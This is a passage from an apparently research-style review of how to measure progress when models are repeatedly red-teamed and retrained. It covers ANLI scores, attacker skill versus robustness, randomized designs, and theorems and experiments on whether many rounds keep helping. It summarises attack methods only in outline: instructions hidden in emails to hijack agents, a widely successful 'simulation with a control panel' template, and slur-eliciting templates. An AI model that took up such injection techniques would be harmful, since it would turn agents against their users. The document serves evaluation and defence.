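The three inference test sets, known together as ANLI, are still in use. At first, general-purpose language models did very poorly on them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that every version smaller than the full model scored at chance, while the full model, given a few examples, scored almost halfway between chance and the best score on round three. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored between 36.6% and 39.7% on round two.

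Scores are now much higher. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, give these averages over the three rounds:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on all three rounds | 56.1% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% |
| Grok 4.7 (on a subset) | 77.9% |

Only RoBERTa was trained specifically for this task. The list does not include the newest models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the best current score may be higher. Smaller open models do worse. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six of them on round three, and the best reached a macro F1 of 66.8 when given 24 worked examples.

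Newer models may have seen the answers during training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model and found text from about 70% of the passages in rounds one and two, as expected for passages from Wikipedia, but very few of the statements that the writers had added. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found almost no effect from this kind of exposure.

The rounds have also kept their order of difficulty. OLMo 3 32B scored 74.0% on round one, 61.1% on round two and 56.8% on round three, after a correction for its preference for certain answers. It was not used in collecting the data, so its lower scores on later rounds cannot be due to writers selecting its mistakes. The passages in rounds one and two came from the same source, so the drop in score between them suggests that people had to write harder statements to fool the stronger target model in round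 two.

Nobody should expect a model to score 100%, because individual checkers in the original collection agreed with the writer's label only 84% to 86% of the time. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) quotes *Lost in Inference* as observing that most of the supposedly wrong answers are to questions on which people may also disagree. If a model scores 78%, some of the 22% it gets wrong may therefore not be real failures.

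### What else changed between rounds

If only the training data had changed from round to round, the falling success rates would be easy to interpret. In practice, the teams changed other things as well:

| | Offensive messages | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | BERT throughout | BERT, then RoBERTa from round two | RoBERTa throughout |
| Extra training data | None | A fact-checking dataset from round two | None |
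| Source material | Suggested topics half the time; conversations in the last stage | Wikipedia; also news, fiction, speech and how-to guides in round three | Annotators' own ideas; real hateful content as inspiration from round three |
| Instructions | Fool the original classifier as well from round two | No change reported | List of weaknesses in round two; ban on templates afterwards; an assigned target group in round four |
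| Tries allowed | Two per point | Five, then ten from round two | No limit reported |
| Pay | No change reported | Higher in later rounds | £16 an hour |

For inference, the switch to RoBERTa probably explains much of the first drop. A RoBERTa trained only on ordinary inference data got 47.6% of the round-one breaks right. Any replacement, even a freshly trained copy of BERT, would have got some of these right, because the round-one test set collects the mistakes of one particular copy. Adding the fact-checking dataset raised the score to 54.0%, and adding the round-one data raised it to 68.7%, so most of the progress on those breaks did not need the attackers' data. The average number of tries may also have risen partly because the rules allowed more of them.

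The rate at which annotators fooled the hate-speech classifier fell from 54.7% in round one to 34.3% in round two, but the two figures cover different kinds of data. In round one, annotators saw the classifier's prediction for every entry as they wrote it. From round two on, half of the entries were small edits to existing ones that reversed the correct label, for example by replacing the group under attack with "the local council". Annotators wrote these edits without seeing the classifier's prediction. The published rates do not separate the edits from the original entries.

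Dinan and colleagues kept conditions the most similar across their first three rounds. They added only one rule, that a message also had to fool the original classifier, and it had little effect because fewer than 1% of messages fooled the latest version but not the original. Their study is therefore the clearest case of retraining itself lowering the success rate, although the rounds were small and the messages were unconfirmed.

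In the hate-speech data, the rate at which annotators fooled the model moved by only a tenth of a percentage point between rounds three and four. This comparison is also fairly clean in design, since both rounds used the same type of model, the same mix of original entries and edits, and the same kind of source material. Vidgen and colleagues nevertheless believe the classifier improved more than the change in the rate suggests, because the annotators were getting better at fooling it.

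## Attackers who learn and attacker groups that change

If Vidgen and colleagues are right that their annotators grew more skilled, their classifier improved in the last two rounds even though the fooling rate stayed flat. A fooling rate depends on both the model and its attackers, so to judge the model alone, a developer has to work out how much the attackers contributed.

### Skill, difficulty and robustness

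The odds of a break are the chance that an attempt succeeds divided by the chance that it fails. A 20% chance gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A simple model of an attack uses the natural logarithm of these odds:

log-odds of a break = attacker's skill + input's difficulty − model's robustness

Difficulty here means how hard the input is for models in general. On this scale, adding 0.7 to an attacker's skill roughly doubles the odds of a break, and adding 0.7 to the model's robustness roughly halves them. Exam designers use formulas like this, called item-response models, to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

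Skill and difficulty are hard to tell apart when attackers can write whatever they like, since part of being skilled is thinking of difficult inputs. But when the task changes, its difficulty can affect the success rate separately from the attackers' skill. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The models acted as agents carrying out tasks for a user, and participants hid instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails. They succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that used tools for jobs like shopping and home automation, and in 2.5% of attempts against agents that worked on code. Participants chose their own targets, so the gap may partly reflect differences in who attacked each kind of agent. Still, a developer who tested tool use in one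 round and coding in the next could see the success rate nearly halve without any change in the model.

Now suppose that people attack version 1 in one round and version 2 in the next. Then:

change in log-odds = change in skill + change in difficulty − change in robustness

The developer measures only the left side, so any values for the three changes on the right that add up to the measured number fit equally well. Running more rounds doesn't help, because each round adds one measurement and three new unknowns. More attacks per round only make the measurement of the left side more precise.

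Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reach a similar conclusion from social science measurement theory. They treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability, which they define by the attackers' goal, resources and information, and by what counts as success. If any of these differs between two rates, the rates estimate different probabilities. They compare this to judging a new drug by its two-year survival rate and the old drug by its three-year rate, which would be unfair no matter how many patients were studied.

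### Letting the same people attack both versions

A developer can get around the problem by saving version 1 and letting the second month's attackers try it as well. Here are two invented examples:

| Attackers | Success against version 1 | Success against version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1, both examples | 20% | – |
| Month 2, first example | 40% | 20% |
| Month 2, second example (novices) | 10% | 10% |

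In the first example, the month-2 attackers break version 1 40% of the time, which is odds of 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and version 2 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. The same people are doing the same task on both versions, so skill and difficulty cancel out. Retraining has therefore cut the odds of a break by a factor of 0.67/0.25, or about 2.7. The attackers' odds against version 1 rose by the same factor between the two months, so the developer would normally see 20% in both months, which looks like no progress.

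In the second example, the rate falls from 20% to 10% only because the attackers are weaker. The developer might announce that failures have halved, but the novices do just as badly against version 1, so the model has not improved.

These calculations treat the rates as exact, but with 100 attempts on each version, the 95% confidence interval for the factor of 2.7 runs from about 1.4 to 5.0. The interval would be wider if a few people had made most of the attempts, because one person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

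The formula also gives each model a single robustness value for all attackers, but retraining works against particular attack styles. Suppose the month-2 attackers fool version 1 mostly with tricks that spread after month 1, and the developer trained version 2 on those same tricks. The gain of 2.7 would then hold for attackers who use those tricks, but someone with a different trick might find version 2 as easy to fool as version 1. There is some evidence that a single value is not enough. In the live competition, attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro more often than any other model, in 8.5% of attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a fixed set of successful attacks on every model, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of them, while Qwen3 VL failed on 53% and Nova 1 Premier on 51%. The ranking depended on which attacks the models faced, though differences between the people who attacked each model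 may also have contributed.

### How attackers change between rounds

People usually get better at a task they repeat. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked each worker to write ten statements in a row about one passage. They report that this produced harder examples because the workers came to understand how the model behaved. The effect of practice is less clear in the prompt-injection competition, where the number of breaks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The researchers removed exact duplicates, so repeating a success didn't add to the count. Since the models stayed the same, a strong practice effect should have increased the number of breaks per attempt. Participants may still have improved, but using up the easiest attacks could have hidden it.

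A single discovery can also raise the rate. In the competition, one participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. Together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, breaks rose sharply when people found templates that worked this widely. If the participant had posted the template online, many others could have had the same success without getting better at finding weaknesses. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a payment scheme meant to discourage such sharing. The organisers put $30 into a pool for each worker assigned to a particular target and task, usually $510 in all, and everyone who succeeded split the money. A worker who explained a trick to a colleague would have had to share the bounty.

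Developers often train their attackers as well. Vidgen and colleagues gave annotators a list of weaknesses to exploit in round two and made the guidelines more detailed after every round. This should have made the annotators more skilled, but some wrote unrealistic entries to fit the list. The ban on templates after round two limited what annotators could do, because some had used templates to exploit a weakness as often as possible. It's unclear whether the instructions as a whole made the annotators more or less successful.

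The effect of tools is easier to measure. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a tool to help people attack Redwood Research's injury classifier. It highlights the words that most influence the classifier's output and suggests replacements. Contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier without the tool and 13 minutes with it. After retraining, the averages were 44 and 26 minutes, at least double the original times both with and without the tool. If the developers had introduced the tool between the two measurements, they would have seen only a rise from 20 minutes to 26, and retraining would have seemed much less useful than it was.

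A language model can be an even more powerful tool. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested their attacking program, GPT-Red, on held-out tasks from the prompt-injection competition. It succeeded substantially more often than the human red-teamers had, though the researchers warn that this doesn't mean it is better than people in general. If some attackers start using such a program between rounds, the fooling rate will probably rise even if the model under attack has improved.

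Pay affects which attacks people bother to make. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so working faster earned more. Some workers saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group, starting with a given letter, and changing only the group and the letter. Wallace, Williams and colleagues instead paid a bonus for each confirmed break, which gave workers a reason to spend longer on a promising idea. Neither project isolated the effect of pay, so it is hard to say how much a change in pay between rounds would matter.

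The mix of attackers can change even if no individual does. Ganguli and colleagues report that about 50 of roughly 300 workers made about 80% of the attacks, so the results can shift noticeably if a dozen of those 50 leave. Suppose the model stays the same, experts succeed in 40% of attempts and novices in 10%, and each group makes half of the attempts. The fooling rate is then 25%. If many experts get bored and their share of attempts falls to a fifth, the rate drops to 16%. If novices give up instead and experts come to make four fifths of the attempts, it rises to 34%.

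New recruits bring different habits as well as different skills. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured how much a model relies on the habits of the people who wrote its training data, using three datasets whose writers were not trying to fool a model. Telling BERT who had written each example raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 52.2% to 56.4%. They also trained BERT without the questions from a group of five writers, then tested it on those questions. For each of five such groups, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random samples of the same size, though the groups were small, so the exact figures are noisy. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

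The new writers' questions might just have been harder. To check, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers one at a time and moved between 10% and 30% of each writer's examples into the training data. If the examples were just harder, training on some of them should have helped little with the rest. On OpenBookQA and on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy on the remaining examples rose quickly by 10 to 20 points, so much of the difficulty had come from unfamiliar style. On the third dataset, MNLI, accuracy hardly changed. Newcomers may therefore fool a retrained model more often than its previous attackers do, even if they are no more skilled.

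Finally, some recorded breaks reflect disagreements about what the model should have done. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the attacks and compared their ratings with the attacker's own. Agreement on the five-point success scale was poor, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 (1 is perfect agreement). When they reduced the scale to success or failure and left out the attacker's rating, kappa rose to 0.55. They also doubted whether some workers had the expertise to judge answers on topics such as making a bomb.

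Disputed breaks matter more as a model improves. Suppose checkers confirm every real break but also wrongly confirm 3% of the attempts that failed. If the true fooling rate is 20%, the measured rate is 20% + 0.03 × 80% = 22.4%. If retraining brings the true rate down to 2%, the measured rate is still 4.9%. The true rate has fallen by a factor of ten, but the measured rate has fallen by a factor of only about four and a half, and more than half of the breaks recorded after retraining are false.

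### Designs that separate the model from its attackers

One remedy is to have people keep attacking an unchanged model alongside the retrained ones. If its fooling rate changes by more than chance would explain, the attackers, their tasks or the checkers must have changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues did this for twenty rounds, and the rate stayed roughly constant, apart from variation that they attribute to different workers. Researchers can compare the retrained model's rate with the unchanged model's rate in the same round, as long as similar people attack both.

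Random assignment makes the two groups of attackers similar on average, including in their pay, tools and experience. Comparing their results therefore estimates the difference in robustness between the versions, for that pool of attackers at that time. Blinding, or not telling attackers which version they face, prevents them from trying less hard against a version they expect to be strong. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers at random and did not tell them which model they were attacking, and Ziegler and colleagues did the same with a new assignment each day. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names but let participants switch between models freely, so better attackers could have chosen some models more often. Most models were each attacked by between 130 and 160 people, but those groups may still have differed in skill.

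The *IH-Challenge* experiment compared two versions of GPT-5-Mini in a single campaign. One was the original, and the other had been retrained by OpenAI to follow higher-priority instructions when a user's message conflicts with them, for example by never using a banned word. A group of 127 workers attacked both versions and succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original and 11.7% against the retrained version, so the odds of success fell by a factor of about 4.3. They averaged 52 attempts per task against the retrained version and 33 against the original, so it is unlikely that they gave up sooner. No worker attacked the same type of task twice, so none could practise a task on one version and repeat it on the other. However, the tasks came from the collection used to train the model, so the improvement on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller.

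Researchers can also hold the inputs fixed. For *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), forty red-teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five settings that differed in how much computation the model used to answer. The researchers then took 20 successful prompts from each setting and tried them on the other four. Because these prompts were already written, the attackers' skill and practice could not affect this second stage. Using only the other four settings also meant that no setting was tested on its own failures.

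Replaying only the attacks that broke version 1 makes version 2 look more robust than it is. This bias can be large. In the competition, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others, while none of the replayed attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Replaying the attacks that broke either version on both versions reduces the bias, but it still can't show what attackers would try next.

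To find out how much of a gain depends on the model's familiarity with particular attackers' habits, a developer can keep some attackers' data out of training. Vidgen and colleagues did this for about half of their test messages, and Geva and colleagues recommend it. The developer could, for example, randomly divide the attackers into two groups, train only on the first group's successful attacks, and then let both groups attack the new version. If the second group succeeds more often, some of the apparent robustness comes from the model having learned the first group's style or favourite tricks.

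### Estimating each attacker's skill

If random assignment is impossible, an item-response model can correct for differences in skill. It estimates a skill score for each attacker and a robustness score for each version, choosing the scores that best explain which attackers broke which versions. Some attackers have to attack both versions for this to work. If one group attacks only version 1 and another attacks only version 2, a strong second group facing a robust model would produce the same results as a weak group facing a weak model.

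Ganguli and colleagues used a closely related method. Their statistical model predicted how harmful a conversation would become from the target model's size and safety training, the worker's average effectiveness, how harmful the worker's plan sounded, and the website through which the worker was hired. Some workers were much more effective than others. The main findings still held after this correction, including that larger models trained by reinforcement learning were harder to attack than smaller ones.

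The correction gave each worker one fixed level of effectiveness, although the project collected attacks from November 2021 to June 2022. It can account for differences in skill between workers, but not for a worker's improvement during the project. An item-response model could give each person a separate skill score for each month, but the skill and robustness scores could then rise together without changing any prediction. To prevent this, some of the attackers would have to attack the same unchanged version of the model every month.

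More recent work has modelled attackers that are themselves language models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They derived a curve that predicts success against a given target from the capability gap between the two models. The curve resembles an item-response model, but uses general capability in place of both the attacker's skill and the target's robustness.

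A model's general capability may be a poor guide to how well it resists human attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models' scores on a test of difficult science questions and the success rate of attacks on them (r = −0.31), and with 13 models it could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but participants' attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A developer comparing how well two versions resist human attack will therefore learn more from having the same people attack both than from comparing the versions' general abilities.

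## Whether many rounds keep helping

Having the same people attack two versions of a model can show that one retraining helped. A developer planning many rounds also needs to know whether the tenth or twentieth retraining will still help. Two groups' answers sound very different. Shirali and colleagues proved that progress can stall after only three versions. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds with human attackers and found that training on the attacks helped mainly in the later rounds.

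### Three versions that never share an error

Shirali and colleagues simplify the loop to prove results about it. The developer trains a classifier on ordinary data. Attackers return its exact error set, with common errors appearing more often than rare ones. The developer trains the next version on a mix that is half ordinary data and half those errors. Every later mix combines the ordinary data and the errors of all earlier versions in equal parts. No real attackers could find every error, but the assumption strengthens a discouraging result, because if progress stalls even with perfect attackers, imperfect ones are unlikely to do better.

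Suppose first that training works perfectly, so each version gets everything in its training mix right. If the first version misses sarcastic insults, the second has trained on all of them and gets them right, though it may miss misspelled insults. The third has trained on both kinds and can only miss something else. No two versions fail on the same input, so if the developer lets the three vote, the two that are right outvote any one that is wrong, and the answer is always right.

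Shirali and colleagues count versions, so they call this three rounds, but it takes only two rounds of attack and retraining. The proof guarantees less about the newest version by itself. No two versions fail on the same input, so at most ten can each fail on more than 10% of inputs, but the newest could be one of them.

### Versions that get 5% wrong

Real training is imperfect, so assume that a perfect classifier exists but training never finds it. Let ε (epsilon) be the largest share of its own training mix that any version gets wrong. The first version fails on at most ε of the ordinary data. The second version's mix has two equal halves, and its average error over them is at most ε, so it fails on at most 2ε of either half. By the same reasoning, the third version fails on at most 3ε of any of its three equal parts.

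The vote goes wrong only where at least two versions fail together. With ε = 0.05, and ordinary data that match the inputs the developer cares about, the calculation is:

- The first version fails on at most 5% of inputs, and the second fails on at most 10% of those, so both fail on at most 0.5%.
- The third version fails on at most 15% of the first version's errors, so those two both fail on at most 0.75%.
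- The second version fails on at most 10% of inputs, and the third fails on at most 15% of those, so both fail on at most 1.5%.

The total is 2.75%, or 11ε² in general, compared with 5% for the first version alone. Because the total depends on ε squared, the relative gain is larger for better models. At ε = 0.01, the vote fails on at most 0.11% of inputs. When ε is above about 0.09, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

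The guarantee weakens if the ordinary data differ from the inputs of interest. Shirali and colleagues measure this difference by comparing how often two classifiers of the kind in use disagree on each set of inputs. The largest gap between the two rates for any such pair, d, adds 8εd to the bound. With d = 0.1, the vote's maximum error rises to 6.75%, though the first version alone could then be wrong on up to 15%. The bound stays close to ε² only if d is about as small as ε.

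### A failure that no version learns

Adding more versions may not reduce the error much further. For any number of versions, three or more, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the vote's error is at least ε²/8. This holds regardless of how the developer weights the old and new data or each version's vote. At ε = 0.05, the minimum error is 0.031%, or one input in 3,200.

With those numbers, suppose each version fails on 40 of 3,200 equally common inputs. One of the 40 is the same every time, and the other 39 are different for each version. The attackers report all 40 after every round, but the shared input is only 2.5% of each set of errors. The next version can therefore fail on it again and still get less than 5% of its training mix wrong, so training never has to fix it.

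This can go on for 40 versions, with new errors each time. After that, each version repeats the errors of an earlier one. It fails on every input in one old error set, which makes up at most 2.5% of the training mix. It also fails on the input that this set shares with the others, but the total error is still at most 5%.

Shirali and colleagues attribute the floor to forgetting. As the series grows, each old set of errors becomes a smaller part of the training mix. The twentieth version trains on 20 equal parts, each 5% of the mix, so it could fail on an entire part and still meet the 5% limit. That part might be the errors from an early round, or even the ordinary data. Giving one part more weight protects it but leaves less weight for the others.

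In this example, a developer who replaces each version with the next would see a lot of failure migration. Every version fails on 1.25% of inputs, so the deployment failure probability never improves. Up to the fortieth version, 39 of the 40 failures are new each time. The saved earlier versions handle all 39 of those inputs correctly, so retraining created these failures. Voting removes them because the other versions get those inputs right. All versions share the remaining failure, which attackers found in the first round. It still works against every later version and against the vote, so worst-case reliability has not improved either.

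The theorem is not a forecast, because it shows that a bad sequence can exist but not that one is typical. Its claim that three versions are about as good as any number also ignores constant factors. The guarantee after three versions is 11ε² and the floor is ε²/8, which is 88 times lower, so later versions could still help a lot. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary from Hardt's own Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says only that progress "can stall after a few iterations".

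The theorem also applies to a vote among several models, whereas developers usually release one retrained model. The theory's guarantee for a single model gets weaker as the mix grows, so the third version could fail on 15% of the ordinary data, compared with 5% for the first.

### When some labels are wrong

So far every input has had a definite right answer. Shirali and colleagues next suppose that a share δ (delta) of inputs have random labels, as a crude model of annotators who disagree. No classifier can be right on more than half of these inputs, so attackers keep finding "errors" among them however good the model becomes.

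Suppose 10% of inputs have random labels and ε is again 5%. The first version is wrong on half of the randomly labelled inputs, which is 5% of all inputs, and it makes real errors on at most another 5%. At least half of what the attackers return is therefore noise. After the developer mixes the returned inputs with the ordinary data, randomly labelled inputs make up at least 30% of the second version's training mix, up from 10%.

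The theorem shows that noise remains a substantial share of the mix for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. Better training makes this worse, for the same reason that disputed breaks matter more as a model improves. This is a strong reason to have other people check each break. The theorem does not apply if the checkers remove the disputed inputs, though they cannot do this perfectly.

### Votes among votes

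A more complicated design can lower the floor. The developer trains three versions as before and combines them in a vote. Attackers then look for errors in the combined vote, and the developer uses these errors to start a second group of three versions. A third group starts from the errors of both earlier votes. The three groups then vote on the final answer, which has an error of order ε³.

| Design | Error at most | With ε = 5% | With ε = 1% | Floor with ε = 5% |
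|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version alone | ε | 5% | 1% | – |
| Vote of three versions | 11ε² | 2.75% | 0.11% | 0.031% |
| Vote of three votes | 543ε³ | 6.8% | 0.054% | 0.006% |

These figures assume that the ordinary data match the inputs of interest. At ε = 5%, the guarantee for nine versions is worse than for three, or even for one. The nine-version design has the better guarantee only when ε is below about 2%. The groups also have to work one after another, because separate teams might find the same weaknesses. A third layer would take 27 versions. Shirali and colleagues knew of no real project with more than 20 rounds, so they stopped at two layers.

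They also analyse a design that can in theory reach zero error. The developer keeps every classifier and adds each new one to a weighted combination, instead of retraining on a growing mix. This resembles boosting, an established way of building one strong classifier from many weak ones. Attackers can find every error in both designs, so the ε² floor comes from how the developer uses the breaks. One form of this design improves too slowly when there are very many possible inputs, and the other requires recalculating weights over all of them.

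### Simulated attackers

To see whether bad sequences arise without anyone constructing them, Shirali and colleagues simulated the basic loop on two standard datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences for the inference task. They trained one classifier on each dataset and kept only the examples it got right, so a classifier with no errors was possible. Then they trained a series of new classifiers of the same type, each time giving more weight to the examples earlier ones had got wrong. A program found every error, as the theory assumes.

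They ran 100 such series on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI. On both datasets, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero. Series that did well early tended to stay ahead, and adding more versions did not fix the bad ones.

The errors that early versions shared helped to predict the vote's later error. For each pair of versions, the researchers took the errors that both made and calculated how many of these the vote also got wrong. On CIFAR-10, this measure after four versions correlated with the vote's error after 25 (r = 0.46). The vote's own error after four versions correlated only weakly with it (r = 0.18, which could be chance). The pattern on SNLI was similar, with a correlation of 0.68 for the measure taken at the sixth version. If the same holds for larger models, developers could better predict whether more rounds will help by checking which failures the versions share, as well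 as how many each one has.

But these classifiers were tiny, with about 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and the original versions got only 73% and 68% of their training examples right. Larger models may fit a mix of old and new errors much more easily. The simulations therefore show that the problem can arise naturally, but they are weak evidence about how soon it would affect a modern model.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

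Wallace and colleagues wanted to know what years of attack and retraining would do, but could not pay for that much work, so they shrank the task. They chose ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects including Michael Faraday's childhood, yellow fever experiments and a corrupt baseball boss. Workers wrote statements that either followed from a paragraph or did not. With so few paragraphs, a few hundred new examples could noticeably improve the model overnight.

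The researchers ran three groups of workers at once. One group saw no model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Both models started as the same RoBERTa model, already trained on three large inference datasets. Each group wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds, and nobody could work in more than one group. At least three other workers checked each statement. If they disagreed, two more joined, and the researchers kept the statement only if four of the five chose the same label.

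People fooled the updated model less often as the rounds went on, while they fooled the unchanged model at roughly the same rate throughout, so the updated model probably did improve.

The attackers also had to work harder. Against the updated model, their sentences became more complex from round to round, while complexity hardly changed in the other two groups. In the last round, a worker fooled the model by writing that Faraday "had at least nine uncles and/or aunts". The paragraph says only that his father was the third of ten children, so the reader has to subtract one and recognize that a father's siblings are uncles and aunts. In the same round, a worker in the group without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, which is close to copying the text.

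The researchers trained a model on each of the three sets of data and tested it on about 1,000 new statements about the same ten paragraphs. Three of the researchers wrote 680 of these statements and five outside specialists wrote the rest, all without a model to attack. The ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. Accuracy with that data then levelled off and its advantage disappeared, while the data from attacks kept helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated version reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%.

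A few hundred difficult statements cover scattered odd cases, and a model may learn little from them before it has learned the basics. This would explain why ordinary data helps more at first. Once the model has learned the easy cases, more of them add little, and difficult ones become more useful.

Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a different model that no worker had attacked, on all three sets:

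| Who wrote the statements | Kept after checking, of 11,000 | Average length in words | ALBERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw no model | 7,684 | 10.1 | 83.1% |
| Workers attacking the unchanged model | 7,102 | 10.9 | 84.6% |
| Workers attacking the updated model | 6,911 | 12.1 | 85.8% |

ALBERT scored 69.1% before this training, so each of the three sets helped a great deal. The attacks on the updated model helped most, even though they were the smallest set, but ALBERT made only about 16% fewer errors with them than with ordinary data. Training on attacks against the unchanged model gave more than half of that advantage. Updating the target seems to help, but much of the benefit comes from asking people to write something difficult.

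The comparison is less favourable to attacks once cost is included. A statement from the attack groups cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because it took longer to write and check. For the same money, a developer could buy 20 rounds of ordinary data or about ten rounds of attacks. Wallace and colleagues still consider attacks the better buy, because accuracy with ordinary data had stopped rising.

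The test may also have favoured the attack data. The specialists set out to write challenging statements, which probably resemble attacks more than ordinary workers' statements do. A second test, which pooled held-out statements from all three groups, gave the same ranking, but about two thirds of that pool came from attackers. The researchers also ran each kind of collection only once, with between 104 and 121 workers. The difference between ordinary data and attacks on the updated model is statistically significant for these datasets (p < 0.01), but other workers might have produced a larger or smaller difference.

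### Do the theorem and the experiment conflict?

The two papers mostly answer different questions. Shirali and colleagues ask whether the loop can reduce a model's errors to zero, while Wallace and colleagues ask whether attacks make better training data than ordinary writing. Attacks could be the better data for 20 rounds and still leave some failures that never go away. Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because accuracy on held-out statements was beginning to level off. Their best model still made more than twice as many errors as people did.

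That levelling off does not confirm the theorem, because the best model's error rate, 15.6%, was far above the floor of ε²/8. Even with ε set at 21%, roughly the error rate of the model trained on ordinary data, the floor is only 0.55%. Something else was limiting the model, perhaps its size or the amount of data. The experiment therefore gives little support to Shirali and colleagues' claim that the bottlenecks in real projects are "inherent to the set-up".

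A "round" also means different things in the theory and the experiment. The theory's attackers return every error at once, while the experiment's attackers wrote 550 statements a round, most of which did not fool the model. It might take dozens of real rounds to find what the ideal attackers find in one, so a model could keep improving through 20 real rounds even if it would stall after three ideal ones. The theory also assumes a fixed ε and unlimited data. In practice, each round adds examples and a developer can switch to a larger model, both of which may reduce ε. If ε halves, the floor falls to a quarter.

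Neither result deals fully with attackers who change their methods in response to the model. The survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner covers a theorem about repeated retraining on data that react in this way. If the reaction is weak enough and the measure of error has a suitable bowl-like shape, each retraining shrinks the model's distance from a stable point by at least a constant factor. If each round halves the distance, about a thousandth of it remains after ten rounds. The theorem does not guarantee this progress if the reaction is too strong, as it may be when all attackers abandon a trick as soon as it is blocked. It also does not cover large neural networks, whose error measures lack the required shape.

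The model at a stable point is the best one for the data it elicits, but another model might do better on the data that other model would elicit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. A developer whose model hardly changes from round to round may have fixed most of its failures, or may be getting the same kinds of attack every time.

### From ten passages to any input

Failures are easier to deplete when there are only ten paragraphs. By the end, the model had trained on about 700 statements about each one. A paragraph about Faraday's family contains a limited number of facts, and after hundreds of statements about his parents and their siblings, a new statement is likely to resemble something in the training data. Reaching the same density for 1,000 paragraphs would take about 700,000 checked statements, and a chat model isn't limited to a fixed list of paragraphs.

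Wallace and colleagues hoped that the difficult examples would also teach more general skills. They tested the final models on two inference datasets unrelated to the ten paragraphs. All three did about as well as the starting model, so 20 rounds brought no measurable gain there. Training on thousands of different paragraphs might teach more general skills, since the model could not rely on knowing the material, but this experiment did not test that. The falling fooling rate shows that repeated attacks can reduce failures in a small area that people search thoroughly, but it gives little reason to expect the same pace when attackers can change the subject.

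Some newer work finds failures without people, which makes many rounds easier to run. In *RL-ADA* (2026), a language model that handles bank customers' requests trains against a larger one that plays the customers. The procedure retrains the weaker model on a mix of 70% failures and 30% successes. Progress went back and forth instead of steadily upward. Training stops when the share of wins stabilizes, but that could happen whether both models are improving or neither is.

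Long loops may also need some data that do not depend on the model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies language models trained partly on text written by earlier models, and finds that a fairly small amount of real data is enough to stabilize the process. This suggests keeping a constant share of ordinary data in an attack loop, though the floor that Shirali and colleagues found applies to any mix.

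The large gain in the *IH-Challenge* experiment, which used human attackers and a recent model, came from a single retraining. Having the retrained model check its own answers for violations cut the attackers' success rate further, from 0.4% to 0.2%. The retraining was clearly worth doing, but the size of its gain doesn't show how much many more rounds would add.

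## The time and effort needed to find the next failure

A fooling rate counts only the inputs that attackers submit. This works well enough while most people can think of a break within a few tries. Once breaks are rare, an attacker may discard dozens of ideas before submitting one, and the fooling rate leaves out that work. When Ziegler and colleagues tested Redwood Research's injury classifier, their software let contractors submit a text only if it had got past the classifier. In the final tests the contractors submitted 1,584 texts, and other contractors confirmed that 84% of them contained an injury. That percentage depends mainly on how well the contractors judged injuries, so retraining could have made the classifier ten times harder to fool without changing it. Contractors would instead have needed more time to produce each text.

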